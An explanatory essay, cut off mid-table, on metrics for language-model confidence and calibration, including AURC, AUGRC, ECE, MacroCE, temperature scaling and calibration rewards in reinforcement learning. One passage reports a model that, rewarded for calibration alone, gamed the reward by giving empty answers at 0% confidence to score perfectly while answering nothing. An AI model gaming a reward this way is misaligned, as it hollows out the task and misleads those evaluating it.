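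The invented model's AUROC is 0.70 on all three exams, so its confidence separates right from wrong answers equally well on each. The area still falls, from 0.938 on the easiest exam to 0.633 on the middle one and 0.165 on the hardest, because the chance level falls from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.1.

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, reports both this area and a corrected version meant to separate ranking quality from accuracy and allow comparisons across benchmarks. Subtracting the chance level isn't enough to separate them. The invented model covers 0.38, 0.27 and 0.07 of the distance from chance to a perfect area of 1, and these values still fall with accuracy.

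The area also depends on whether the analyst is looking for right answers or for errors. On the hardest exam, the invented model's 1,000 answers give an area of 0.165 for finding right answers and 0.939 for finding errors by their low confidence. The chance level for finding errors on this exam is 0.9.

### The risk–coverage curve

An operator can also use confidence to decide which questions a model should answer, discarding the least confident answers first. Coverage is the share of questions that remain, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. If confidence is informative, selective risk falls as coverage shrinks.

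Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under this curve (AURC) as a measure of confidence, with lower values being better. In one of their examples, an image classifier had an error rate of 29% on all 10,000 test images, but only about 6% on the half it was most confident about. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula for *N* answers, sorted from most to least confident:

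AURC = (1/*N*) Σ *R*ᵢ

Here *R*ᵢ is the error rate among the *i* most confident answers. If confidence is random, the expected AURC is the model's overall error rate, so AURC depends heavily on accuracy.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports AUROC and AURC for two models. One of them, Jais, had an AUROC of 0.615 on the English questions and 0.595 on the Arabic ones, with overlapping 95% intervals. Its AURC differed much more clearly, at 0.520 in English and 0.607 in Arabic. Since the ranking was about equally good in both languages, most of the AURC difference probably reflects a higher error rate on the Arabic questions. The paper used different benchmarks for the two languages, so the questions themselves may account for the difference.

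Tied confidence scores are a practical problem for AURC, and language models that state round percentages produce many of them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticizes earlier software for treating tied answers as if they had an order, which adds noise. On the hardest exam, the invented model's AURC would be 0.70 if the data file listed the right answers first within each confidence level, and 0.93 if it listed them last. Averaged over all possible orders, the AURC is 0.847.

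### Correcting the area for accuracy

Geifman and colleagues wanted a measure they could compare across problems, so they subtracted the best AURC that a model with the same error rate could achieve. The best possible confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Selective risk is then zero until the right answers run out, and rises to the overall error rate *r* as the wrong ones are added. The area is approximately

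*r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*).

What remains after subtraction is the excess AURC. It is zero for a perfect ranking at any accuracy, but it still changes with accuracy for an imperfect one. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, cite several papers that demonstrate this, and the invented model shows it too:

| | Accuracy 90% | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 10% |
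|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AURC | 0.059 | 0.372 | 0.847 |
| Best possible AURC | 0.005 | 0.153 | 0.670 |
| Excess AURC | 0.054 | 0.219 | 0.177 |
| AUGRC | 0.032 | 0.200 | 0.432 |
| Best possible AUGRC | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.405 |

Traub and colleagues attribute the problem to the weight AURC gives to confident errors. If a model's most confident answer is wrong, selective risk starts at 100%, and the error counts again in every average taken as less confident answers are added. Among 1,000 answers ranked by confidence, an error ranked first adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one ranked 500th.

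They found a case where this misranked two confidence methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One method had both higher accuracy and a better ranking, but the other had the better AURC because of a few very confident errors. The photographs behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC could also mislead on a language benchmark with mistakes in its answer key, since a model may be most confident where it is right and the key is wrong.

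Their replacement is the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). It uses the share of all questions that the model both answers and gets wrong, instead of the error rate among the answered ones. An error in first place then counts only about twice as much as one in 500th place. AUGRC has an exact relation to accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

The second term is the best possible value at that accuracy. If we correct fully for accuracy by subtracting this term and dividing by *a*(1 − *a*), we get 1 − AUROC, which is 0.30 for the invented model on every exam.

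Traub and colleagues don't want that correction for their purpose, because they consider it a flaw that AUROC is unaffected by accuracy. An operator can reduce undetected errors either by catching more errors or by using a model that makes fewer. Unlike AURC, AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same. When they ranked 13 confidence methods on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. They tested only image classifiers, but AUGRC can be applied to any set of answers marked right or wrong.

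Yu and colleagues report both families of measures for language models. They compared training methods on three models of seven to eight billion parameters and four question sets, using accuracy, ECE, AUROC, AUGRC and the average accuracy among retained answers, which equals 1 − AURC. The results for the Mistral model disagree about one method, Rewarding Doubt, which trains only the model's stated confidence:

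| Mistral, average of four question sets | Before training | After Rewarding Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42.9% | 29.1% |
| AUROC | 0.743 | 0.802 |
| Average accuracy among retained answers | 0.576 | 0.489 |

Training improved the model's confidence as measured by AUROC, but it lowered the average accuracy of the answers an operator would keep when using that confidence to filter them. With random confidence, this average would equal overall accuracy, so confidence added roughly 15 points before training and 20 points after. That improvement of about 5 points was smaller than the 14-point drop in overall accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because Yu and colleagues took confidence from repeated samples before training and from the model's own statement afterwards.

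Some of the lost accuracy came from abstention. The trained model declined to answer 34.5% of the questions in one set and 27.6% in another, and Yu and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. If the model gave its refusals low confidence, they would also have raised its AUROC, because they would be wrong answers with lower confidence than most right ones.

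## Why a real gain in calibration can look small

A headline score such as ECE or the Brier score is an average over every answer in a question set. If a model's confidence improves on only some of the answers, the average moves by

change in score = share of answers affected × average change on those answers.

For the Brier score, the overall improvement is exactly the improvement on the affected answers multiplied by their share of all answers. The same holds for ECE if the affected answers make up whole confidence groups and the improvement is measured as the change in each group's gap between average confidence and accuracy. A 20-point improvement on one answer in five therefore improves the overall score by 4 points, and the same improvement on one answer in fifty improves it by 0.4 points.

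### A gain on one answer in five

Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions. It gives 800 answers 5% confidence, and all of them are wrong. It gives the other 200 answers 90% confidence, and half of them are right. A user would ignore the doubtful answers and rely on the confident ones, where confidence is 40 percentage points too high. Now suppose the model learns to give those 200 answers 70% confidence instead of 90%.

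| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap among the confident answers | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ECE | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Brier score | 0.084 | 0.060 |
| AUROC | 0.944 | 0.944 |

The error on the answers that matter to the user has halved, but ECE has fallen by only four points. The 800 doubtful answers contribute 0.04 (0.8 × 0.05) to ECE both before and after. RMS error falls by more because squaring gives the large gap more weight. The Brier score improves by 0.32 on each confident wrong answer and gets worse by 0.08 on each confident right one. That is an average improvement of 0.12 on a fifth of the answers, or 0.024 overall. AUROC doesn't change because the order of the answers by confidence is the same.

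The drop in ECE is even smaller when the test includes more questions on which the model easily doubts its answers. With another 9,000 questions that the model answers wrongly at 5% confidence, ECE would fall only from 0.057 to 0.053, although the 200 confident answers improve exactly as before.

### Restating confidence and separating answers

In this example, the model lowers every "90%" to "70%" without changing which answers it is more confident in. A model can also improve by giving different confidence to answers that used to get the same confidence. In Murphy's decomposition, the first change can improve reliability, but only the second can raise resolution.

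The hypothetical model from the three exams reports 90% confidence on 40% of its wrong answers. Suppose it learns to report 30% on a quarter of these confident errors instead. The table compares this change with one that only relabels the model's confidence, replacing every 90% with 50% and every 30% with 10%.

| | Original model | Doubts a quarter of its confident errors | Restates confidence lower |
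|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, any accuracy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| ECE at 10% accuracy | 0.464 | 0.410 | 0.176 |
| Brier score at 10% accuracy | 0.351 | 0.286 | 0.132 |
| ECE at 90% accuracy | 0.144 | 0.150 | 0.496 |
| Brier score at 90% accuracy | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.336 |

Better separation raises AUROC by the same amount on both exams but lowers the Brier score nine times as much on the hard one. The model lowers its confidence on 90 of its 360 confident errors on the hard exam and on 10 of its 40 on the easy exam. Each change cuts that answer's squared error from 0.81 to 0.09, a drop of 0.72. The affected answers make up 9% of the hard exam and 1% of the easy one, so the Brier score falls by 0.09 × 0.72 = 0.065 on the hard exam and by 0.01 × 0.72 = 0.007 on the easy one.

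On the easy exam, ECE gets slightly worse. The model was already underconfident at both levels, and lowering its confidence by 60 points on 1% of its answers widens the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.6 points.

Restating can look like a bigger gain than it is. On the hard exam, lowering confidence on every answer improves both headline scores far more than learning to recognize errors does. Lower confidence is largely how o3 reduced its calibration error on HLE. On the easy exam, the same change makes the scores much worse.

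Recalibrating both versions perfectly before comparing them removes the effect of restating. The Brier score of the model that learned to doubt its errors then falls from 0.085 to 0.081 on the hard exam and from 0.083 to 0.079 on the easy one. Better separation therefore lowers the score on either exam by only about 0.004 more than restating alone could have.

### Small gains and small samples

A small gain can also disappear in sampling error. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the share of right answers in each group will differ a little from the group's average confidence by chance. These differences add up in ECE instead of cancelling, so the measured error is above zero on average.

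Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, showed this with simulated models whose true calibration they knew. They gave a perfectly calibrated model the confidence distribution of a real image classifier, drew 200 answers, sorted them by confidence into 15 intervals, and repeated the process a million times. The measured errors were systematically well above zero. The bias grows as the true error shrinks, so it is largest for the well-calibrated models that training is supposed to produce.

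This bias can hide most of an improvement. Suppose a model's 500 answers fall into ten groups of 50, with accuracies of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If its confidence is four points too high in every group, the measured ECE will average about 0.056. If training then removes all the overconfidence, the measured ECE will still average about 0.045. The measured error falls by only 0.011, although the true error has fallen by 0.04.

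Roelofs and colleagues also tested how many answers it takes to tell a miscalibrated model from a calibrated one, using the RMS version of the error. They needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a true error of two points, and with fewer than 500 they could detect only errors above ten points. Many language-model benchmarks have only a few hundred questions.

They recommend groups with equal numbers of answers, which gave less bias than equal intervals, and an estimator that corrects for chance. One such estimator subtracts the expected bias in each group. Another, which they devised, uses the largest number of groups for which accuracy still rises with confidence from each group to the next. In a test on ten image classifiers, choosing among three recalibration methods by the usual measure gave the best method three times, while choosing by their own measure did so seven times. The Brier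 score avoids this bias because it doesn't use groups.

### Training with a Brier-type reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn a high reward. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtracted the squared difference between confidence and outcome from this reward.

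The reward must include correctness as well as calibration. A model that honestly reports its probability *q* of being right expects a reward of *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. When trained with a reward for calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00, and its accuracy was zero.

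The logarithmic score can create the same incentive even with a reward for correctness, because its penalty has no upper limit. A model trained this way also stopped answering on an artificial prediction task with very uncertain outcomes, but it kept answering real questions.

The main experiment used a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Two separate training runs started from the same base model:

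| HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Training for correctness alone lowered ECE by 0.16, even though the model's confidence became less informative. All of that gain came from accuracy, which rose by 23 points. The trained model's ECE equals its error rate, as it would for a model that is always certain. If the base model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 93% and rose by about 7 points in training, which accounts for the 16-point drop in ECE.

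*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns that ECE can fall trivially in this way during training, so it also reports a "positive calibration error", which counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. This metric would ignore the underconfidence that raised the invented model's ECE on the easy exam. Accuracy would still affect it, though, since an always-certain model's error would fall by one point for each point of accuracy gained.

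The two trained models are almost equally accurate, so the further drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 must come from changes in confidence. The calibration reward also improved the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, but the correctness-only model could have reached 0.23 by stating 63% confidence for every answer. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, a substantial gain in how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, yet this accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.16 improvement in the Brier score.

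Damani and colleagues showed the difference more directly by plotting accuracy at each confidence level. The model trained only for correctness gave nearly all its answers 90% to 100% confidence. On six other question sets, its answers with 80% to 90% confidence were right only about 30% of the time. The model trained for calibration used the whole confidence scale, and on HotpotQA its accuracy closely followed its stated confidence.

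The same two models gave very different headline results on datasets they hadn't trained on. CommonsenseQA, listed in this table, is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Question set and reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correctness only | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| SimpleQA, with calibration | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K, correctness only | 80.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
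| GSM8K, with calibration | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA, correctness only | 90.8% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| CommonsenseQA, with calibration | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The headline scores improved most on SimpleQA, where AUROC improved least. Even after the gains, the model's Brier score on SimpleQA was more than twice the 0.11 it would have got by assigning 12% confidence to every answer.

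On CommonsenseQA, the calibration reward made both headline scores worse, although the model became much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Damani and colleagues explain that the model rewarded only for correctness gives confidences of 85% to 100% on every question set, which happens to match its accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

On GSM8K, both models have an ECE of 0.20, but for different reasons. The correctness-only model is overconfident. The model trained with the calibration reward gets 86.3% right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.137 of its ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. Someone who looked only at ECE would conclude that the calibration reward had no effect.

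### When training only restates confidence

Training with the same reward doesn't always improve separation much. When Damani and colleagues trained a newer Qwen model with eight billion parameters, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.34 to 0.23, but AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58. In the mathematics experiment by Wang and colleagues, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve.

Wang and colleagues trace this to the confidence values the model favored before training. They prove that, in a simplified version of the training process, the adjustment to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model gives it. A model that nearly always gives 90% or 95% hardly ever gives 40%, so it has little chance to learn which answers deserve 40%.

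Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on its own answers, but replaces the confidence stated in each answer with the average of the model's success rate on the question and that answer's score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). The training data contain equal numbers of answers at each confidence level. They report that CalibSFT improved both calibration and separation for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested.

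Finlay and colleagues give an especially clear example of restating. They compared CALIBER with other methods, including CoCA-lite, which asks the model for its confidence before it starts reasoning and rewards confidence that matches the model's success rate over several attempts. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with CoCA-lite had an ECE of 0.023 on similar problems, almost the same as CALIBER's 0.022. But its AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.797 for CALIBER.

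Its scores on the mathematics problems and three other sets match those of a model that always reports 80.5% confidence. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions.

| | Accuracy | ECE, CoCA-lite | ECE, always 80.5% | Brier score, CoCA-lite | Brier score, always 80.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
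| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.190 | 0.191 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The model had apparently learned roughly how often it was right on its training problems and went on reporting that figure everywhere.

### CALIBER on easy and hard questions

CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and training compares this estimate with its success rate over many attempts. After answering, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and training compares this estimate with whether the answer was correct. The scores below use the second estimate and are for a model with seven billion parameters.

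| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before | 76.1% | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.644 |
| Mathematics, after | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 |
| SimpleQA, before | 5.1% | 0.720 | 0.585 | 0.592 |
| SimpleQA, after | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.669 |

On mathematics, the rise in accuracy accounts for very little of the gain. If confidence behaviour had stayed the same, the 1.9-point rise could have lowered ECE or the Brier score by at most 0.019. The rest came from changes in confidence. These included better separation, since the final Brier score is well below the 0.172 that a constant confidence of 78% would have given. The figures may slightly overstate the gain because Finlay and colleagues used ECE and AUROC on these same problems to choose which saved version of each model to report.

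On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly changed, so the much larger drop in the headline scores came mostly from lower confidence. After training, the model's average confidence was 46.8% on its right answers and 33.9% on its wrong ones, or 34.5% overall. Before training, the overall average was about 77%, assuming the model was overconfident at every level. This 42-point fall accounts for the whole improvement in ECE.

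Lower confidence alone could also have produced all of the improvement in the Brier score. If the trained model had given every answer its average confidence of 34.5%, its Brier score would have been 0.135, better than the 0.163 it achieved. The model separates correct from incorrect answers somewhat better than before, but on this set varying its confidence hurt its Brier score more than it helped.

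### An agent that predicts its own failure

When a model acts over many steps, its calibration error can also fall sharply while its ability to separate successes from failures improves only slightly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to state at each step of a task how likely it was to succeed in the end. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. AUROC over the first three steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, compared with 0.02 for a control model trained only to use the right output format.

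The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and it could recognize these from its first step. It was worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Like the predictor that uses only a question's difficulty, such an agent is mainly useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person.

In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, Hathidara examined the most confident tenth of the model's steps. In ALFWorld, these steps were 1.55 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful attempt before training, and 4.33 times as likely after. AUROC, computed over all steps from the same confidence scores, showed a less striking rise, from 0.517 to 0.681. However, a predictor that used only the step's position and the length of the model's output reached 0.787, so part of the improvement may come from recognizing how far along an attempt is. Adjusted for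 position and length, the model's AUROC rose from 0.534 to 0.626.

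## Comparing models at equal accuracy

Several research groups have looked for a way to compare two models' calibration when one gets more questions right. Most of their methods change the mix of right and wrong answers used to compute the score so that it is the same for both models.

### Equal weight for right and wrong answers

Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, studied a system that searches Wikipedia for relevant passages and copies a short answer from them. To see how accuracy affects ECE, they resampled the system's answers so that 10%, 50% or 90% of them were right. ECE was 0.70 at 10% accuracy, 0.34 at 50% and 0.08 at 90%, though all the answers came from the same system.

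They proposed the macro-average calibration error, or MacroCE, as an alternative. It takes the average error on right answers and the average error on wrong ones, and gives the two equal weight however many answers of each kind there are:

MacroCE = ½[(1 − μ₁) + μ₀]

As before, μ₁ is the model's average confidence on its right answers and μ₀ is its average confidence on its wrong answers. MacroCE is 0 if a model has 100% confidence in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one, and 0.5 if it gives every answer the same confidence. MacroCE depends only on the separation μ₁ − μ₀, so it is 0.38 on all three exams for the invented model that reports 90% or 30% confidence.

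On the resampled answers, MacroCE stayed between 0.44 and 0.46. This result was almost guaranteed, because resampling changes the number of right and wrong answers but not the system's confidence in them.

### Temperature scaling

Si and colleagues used MacroCE to re-examine temperature scaling, the most common way to recalibrate a model. A model first produces a raw score *z* for each candidate answer, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every score by a number τ, the temperature, before the conversion:

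confidence = exp(*z*/τ) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ/τ)

The sum runs over all the candidates. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. With two candidates whose scores are 2 and 0, confidence in the first is 88% at a temperature of 1 and 62% at 4. The candidate with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Analysts choose the temperature on a separate set of questions.

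The researchers trained their system on questions that people had typed into Google, chose the temperature on held-out questions of the same kind, and then tested the system on HotpotQA:

| HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before temperature scaling | 24.9% | 0.410 | 0.457 |
| After temperature scaling | 24.9% | 0.125 | 0.455 |

Scaling reduced ECE by more than two thirds but barely changed MacroCE. In more detailed results for the same dataset, average confidence fell from 75% to 45% on right answers and from 67% to 36% on wrong ones. Both averages moved down by about 30 points, toward the overall accuracy, so the gap between them hardly changed.

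A temperature also works only at the accuracy of the answers used to tune it. When Si and colleagues tuned the temperature on answers that were 90% right and tested it on answers that were 10% right, ECE was 0.81. When they swapped the two sets, ECE was 0.64.

### MacroCE and honest confidence

MacroCE solves one problem but creates another, because a model doesn't get its best score by reporting its real chance of being right. Suppose a model with accuracy *a* believes that one of its answers has probability *q* of being right, and reports confidence *p*. Leaving out a constant factor, that answer adds an expected

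*q*(1 − *p*)/*a* + (1 − *q*)*p*/(1 − *a*)

to MacroCE. This is a straight line in *p*, so the best report is always at one end of the scale. Raising *p* helps if *q*/*a* is greater than (1 − *q*)/(1 − *a*), which simplifies to *q* > *a*. The model should therefore claim 100% confidence whenever an answer is likelier to be right than its average answer, and 0% otherwise.

On an exam with 10% accuracy, that means complete certainty about an answer with a 15% chance of being right. The invented model shows the effect on its hardest exam:

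| Confidence levels reported | MacroCE | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30%, the original levels | 0.380 | 0.464 | 0.351 |
| 18% and 4%, the true shares of right answers | 0.471 | 0 | 0.085 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.300 | 0.380 | 0.380 |

The perfectly calibrated version has the worst MacroCE. The version with the best MacroCE gives 100% confidence to 440 answers, 360 of which are wrong. The Brier score, a proper score, ranks the perfectly calibrated version best and the version with the best MacroCE worst.

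Si and colleagues' results fit this calculation. Their recalibration method, ConsCal, compares the model's final answer with the answers of five versions of the model saved during training. It assigns 100% confidence if enough of the versions agree and 0% otherwise. Si and colleagues also tried a graded variant that uses the share of versions that agree. On the Google questions, the graded variant had a better ECE (0.267 against 0.331) but a worse MacroCE (0.355 against 0.317).

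Rounding confidence scores can also lower MacroCE on its own. One test used a version of the system that chooses one passage before looking for an answer. Rounding its most confident answers up to 100% and the rest down to 0%, with the share rounded up matching the system's accuracy, lowered MacroCE from 0.448 to 0.364. ConsCal reached 0.312, so agreement between saved versions of the model added information beyond the rounding.

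The best evidence for MacroCE is a study with human volunteers. Twenty people, five in each of four conditions, each judged whether the system's answers to 100 questions were right. Their judgments were scored with F1, which is high when people accept most of the right answers and few of the wrong ones. F1 was 0.46 with no confidence shown, 0.48 with the original confidence, 0.54 after temperature scaling and 0.58 with ConsCal. ConsCal was therefore more useful than temperature scaling, as MacroCE had indicated, even though temperature scaling had a far better ECE.

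However, the volunteers had to accept or reject each answer, which suits a method that reports only 100% or 0%. Someone deciding how much to bet on an answer needs to know whether its chance of being correct is 60% or 95%. Si and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need intermediate confidence values to convey uncertainty, whereas MacroCE favors values near 100% or 0%.

### Plotting calibration against accuracy

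An analyst with enough models can compare them at equal accuracy without changing the mix of answers. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues plotted the ECE of many image classifiers against their error rates on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each family of classifiers included models of several sizes and so covered a range of accuracies, which let the researchers compare two families where their ranges overlapped.

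After temperature scaling, the larger models in most families were more accurate but had somewhat higher ECE. At any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family with an older design. Changing a BiT model's size changed its accuracy and ECE, but no size matched the transformers on both. The amount of training data explained little of the difference. For one BiT model, ECE after scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million training images.

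Minderer and colleagues plotted their results before and after temperature scaling because general overconfidence or underconfidence can hide differences between model families. Several families overlapped before scaling and separated after it.

These comparisons use the answers each model gave, at its actual accuracy. So does the comparison of the two models with 46% accuracy on HLE, whose calibration errors were 20 and 51. But two models chosen in advance will seldom be equally accurate, and for a large model there may be no equally accurate model to compare it with.

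### Three methods for a pair of models

Yang and colleagues designed the ACE ("accuracy-controlled evaluation") framework to compare any two models, however much their accuracies differ. Its three methods are instance-aligned calibration (in plainer terms, shared outcomes), distribution-aligned calibration (reweighting) and candidate-aligned calibration (shared candidates).

**Shared outcomes.** The analyst keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and computes ECE or the Brier score on those. On this subset the two models have the same accuracy:

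accuracy = both right / (both right + both wrong)

The two models in the earlier example that always report 90% confidence are either both right or both wrong on 700 of their 1,000 questions. On those 700 their scores are identical, so the 0.16 difference in Brier score disappears. The analyst can also look only at the questions both models got wrong, to see which was more confident in its wrong answers.

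**Reweighting.** The analyst keeps every answer but changes how much it counts. If model A is right with frequency *a*_A and the weaker model B with frequency *a*_B, A's answers get the weights

*a*_B / *a*_A for right answers, and (1 − *a*_B) / (1 − *a*_A) for wrong ones.

The analyst weights model A's right and wrong answers so that its weighted accuracy equals model B's actual accuracy, then computes A's ECE or Brier score with those weights. To take the invented model from 90% accuracy to 10%, each right answer gets a weight of 1/9 and each wrong answer a weight of 9. The weighted ECE is 0.464, the same as the model's score on the hardest exam. Two models with the same confidence behaviour therefore always get the same score. MacroCE applies the same weighting to the absolute error, but always sets the weighted accuracy to 50%.

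**Shared candidates.** The analyst puts both models' answers to each question into one pool, and each model rates every answer in it, its own and the other's. The Brier score is then

average over all candidates of (confidence that the candidate is right − outcome)²,

with an outcome of 1 for a right candidate and 0 for a wrong one. The share of right candidates is the same for both models because they rate the same pool. Michael and colleagues' HaluEval test fixed accuracy in much the same way, with ready-made answers.

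Of these methods, only shared candidates ensures that neither model's answers affect its own base rate more than its rival's. As with forecasts of outside events, the uncertainty terms cancel, and a model gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its honest confidence. But the method tests how well a model grades a set of answers, and a model may grade a set differently from how it rates the one answer it chose to give. Yang and colleagues note that the ratings can also reveal self-preference, where a model is more confident in its own answer than in another answer with better support.

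### How often the ranking changes

Yang and colleagues tested 14 configurations of open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-OSS families and compared them in eight pairs. Three pairs contrasted a small model with a large one, and five contrasted less and more reasoning in the same model. The researchers ran each pair on five question sets, which ranged from 198 questions (GPQA Diamond) to 2,841 (MMLU-Pro). They measured confidence by asking the model for a percentage, by P(True) and by agreement among ten samples.

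Besides the correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE, the paper reports how often the ranking reversed, meaning that the model with the better raw score had the worse score after one of the adjustments. For pairs that differed in size, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53% (eight of 15 cases, from three pairs and five question sets), depending on the method, the metric and the source of confidence. For pairs that differed in reasoning, it reached 65%.

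Each combination of model pair, question set and confidence source is one case, giving 120 cases. None of the three methods reversed the ECE ranking in 28.3% of cases. Shared candidates alone reversed it in 20.8%, shared outcomes and reweighting together in 20.0%, and all three in 10.0%. MMLU-Pro had the most stable rankings, with no reversal in half of its cases.

Reversals were much more common when the two models' accuracies differed by more than ten points, but above ten points they didn't become steadily more common as the gap grew.

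When confidence came from repeated samples, reweighting reversed the ECE ranking in 6.2% of cases on the two factual question sets and in 41.7% on the three reasoning sets.

The pair of Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, with stated confidence, shows what these reversals look like:

| Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA | ECE, 7 billion parameters | ECE, 72 billion | Brier, 7 billion | Brier, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
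| Raw scores | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.312 | 0.205 |
| Shared outcomes | 0.270 | 0.276 | 0.257 | 0.267 |
| Reweighting | 0.328 | 0.400 | 0.312 | 0.387 |
| Shared candidates | 0.284 | 0.186 | 0.279 | 0.183 |

The small model got 41.4% right and the large model 71.7%. The large model has clearly better raw scores, but it is almost level with the small model on shared outcomes and looks clearly worse after reweighting. When both models rate the same candidates, the large model is again ahead by about ten points.

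Reweighting counts each of the large model's wrong answers about twice and each right answer as a little more than half an answer. The model's raw and reweighted Brier scores imply an average squared error of about 0.64 on its wrong answers. The small model's average squared error on its wrong answers can be at most 0.53, because its overall Brier score is only 0.312. The large model was therefore more confident in its mistakes, though it made half as many.

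Yang and colleagues found similar reversals on tasks with partial credit. They asked the same two models to write programs and to follow instructions with several requirements, and to predict the share of tests they would pass or requirements they would meet. The large model's raw ECE was 8.0 points lower on programs and 5.8 points lower on instructions. After reweighting, the small model's ECE was lower by 8.5 and 3.1 points.

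### How firm the reversals are

Many of these reversals are between models with close scores. To check them, Yang and colleagues drew 2,000 new samples of the questions and repeated every comparison. Across both metrics and all three methods, 265 of the 720 comparisons showed a reversal, but only 122 of those stayed reversed in at least 95% of the new samples.

A stricter test counts a reversal only when the raw and adjusted differences are both clearly different from zero and have opposite signs. Under this test, at least one method reversed the ECE ranking in 25.8% of the 120 cases, down from 71.7%. For the Brier score, the share fell from 70.0% to 37.5%. Raw rankings are therefore often unreliable even under the stricter test, but the evidence does not show that most of them reverse.

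The adjustments also reduce precision somewhat. Using only shared outcomes kept between 55% and 93% of the questions. Reweighting keeps every answer but relies heavily on a few when the weights are very unequal. The loss from reweighting was small in most of the 120 cases, but in five the effective sample size was less than half the actual size, and in one of those it was only 14%.

Some of the published figures also seem to be wrong. In the comparison of the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS models, the adjusted scores are the same as those from comparing each model with its own low-reasoning setting. On TriviaQA, for example, the smaller model has the lower accuracy of the pair, so reweighting should leave its ECE at 0.250, but the table gives 0.311, the value after reweighting to the accuracy of its low-reasoning setting. If the reversal rates were calculated from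 these figures, one of the three size comparisons needs recalculating.

### A reversal without worse self-knowledge

Reweighting answers to equalize accuracy can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose model A gets 80% of its answers right and always reports 80% confidence. If we reweight its answers to lower its accuracy to 40%, its reported confidence stays at 80%, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.40. Model B gets 40% right without reweighting and always reports 60% confidence, so its ECE is 0.20. At equal accuracy, B therefore looks better calibrated than A, even though A was perfectly calibrated before reweighting.

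| | Accuracy | Confidence | Raw ECE | ECE after reweighting to 40% | ECE on shared outcomes |
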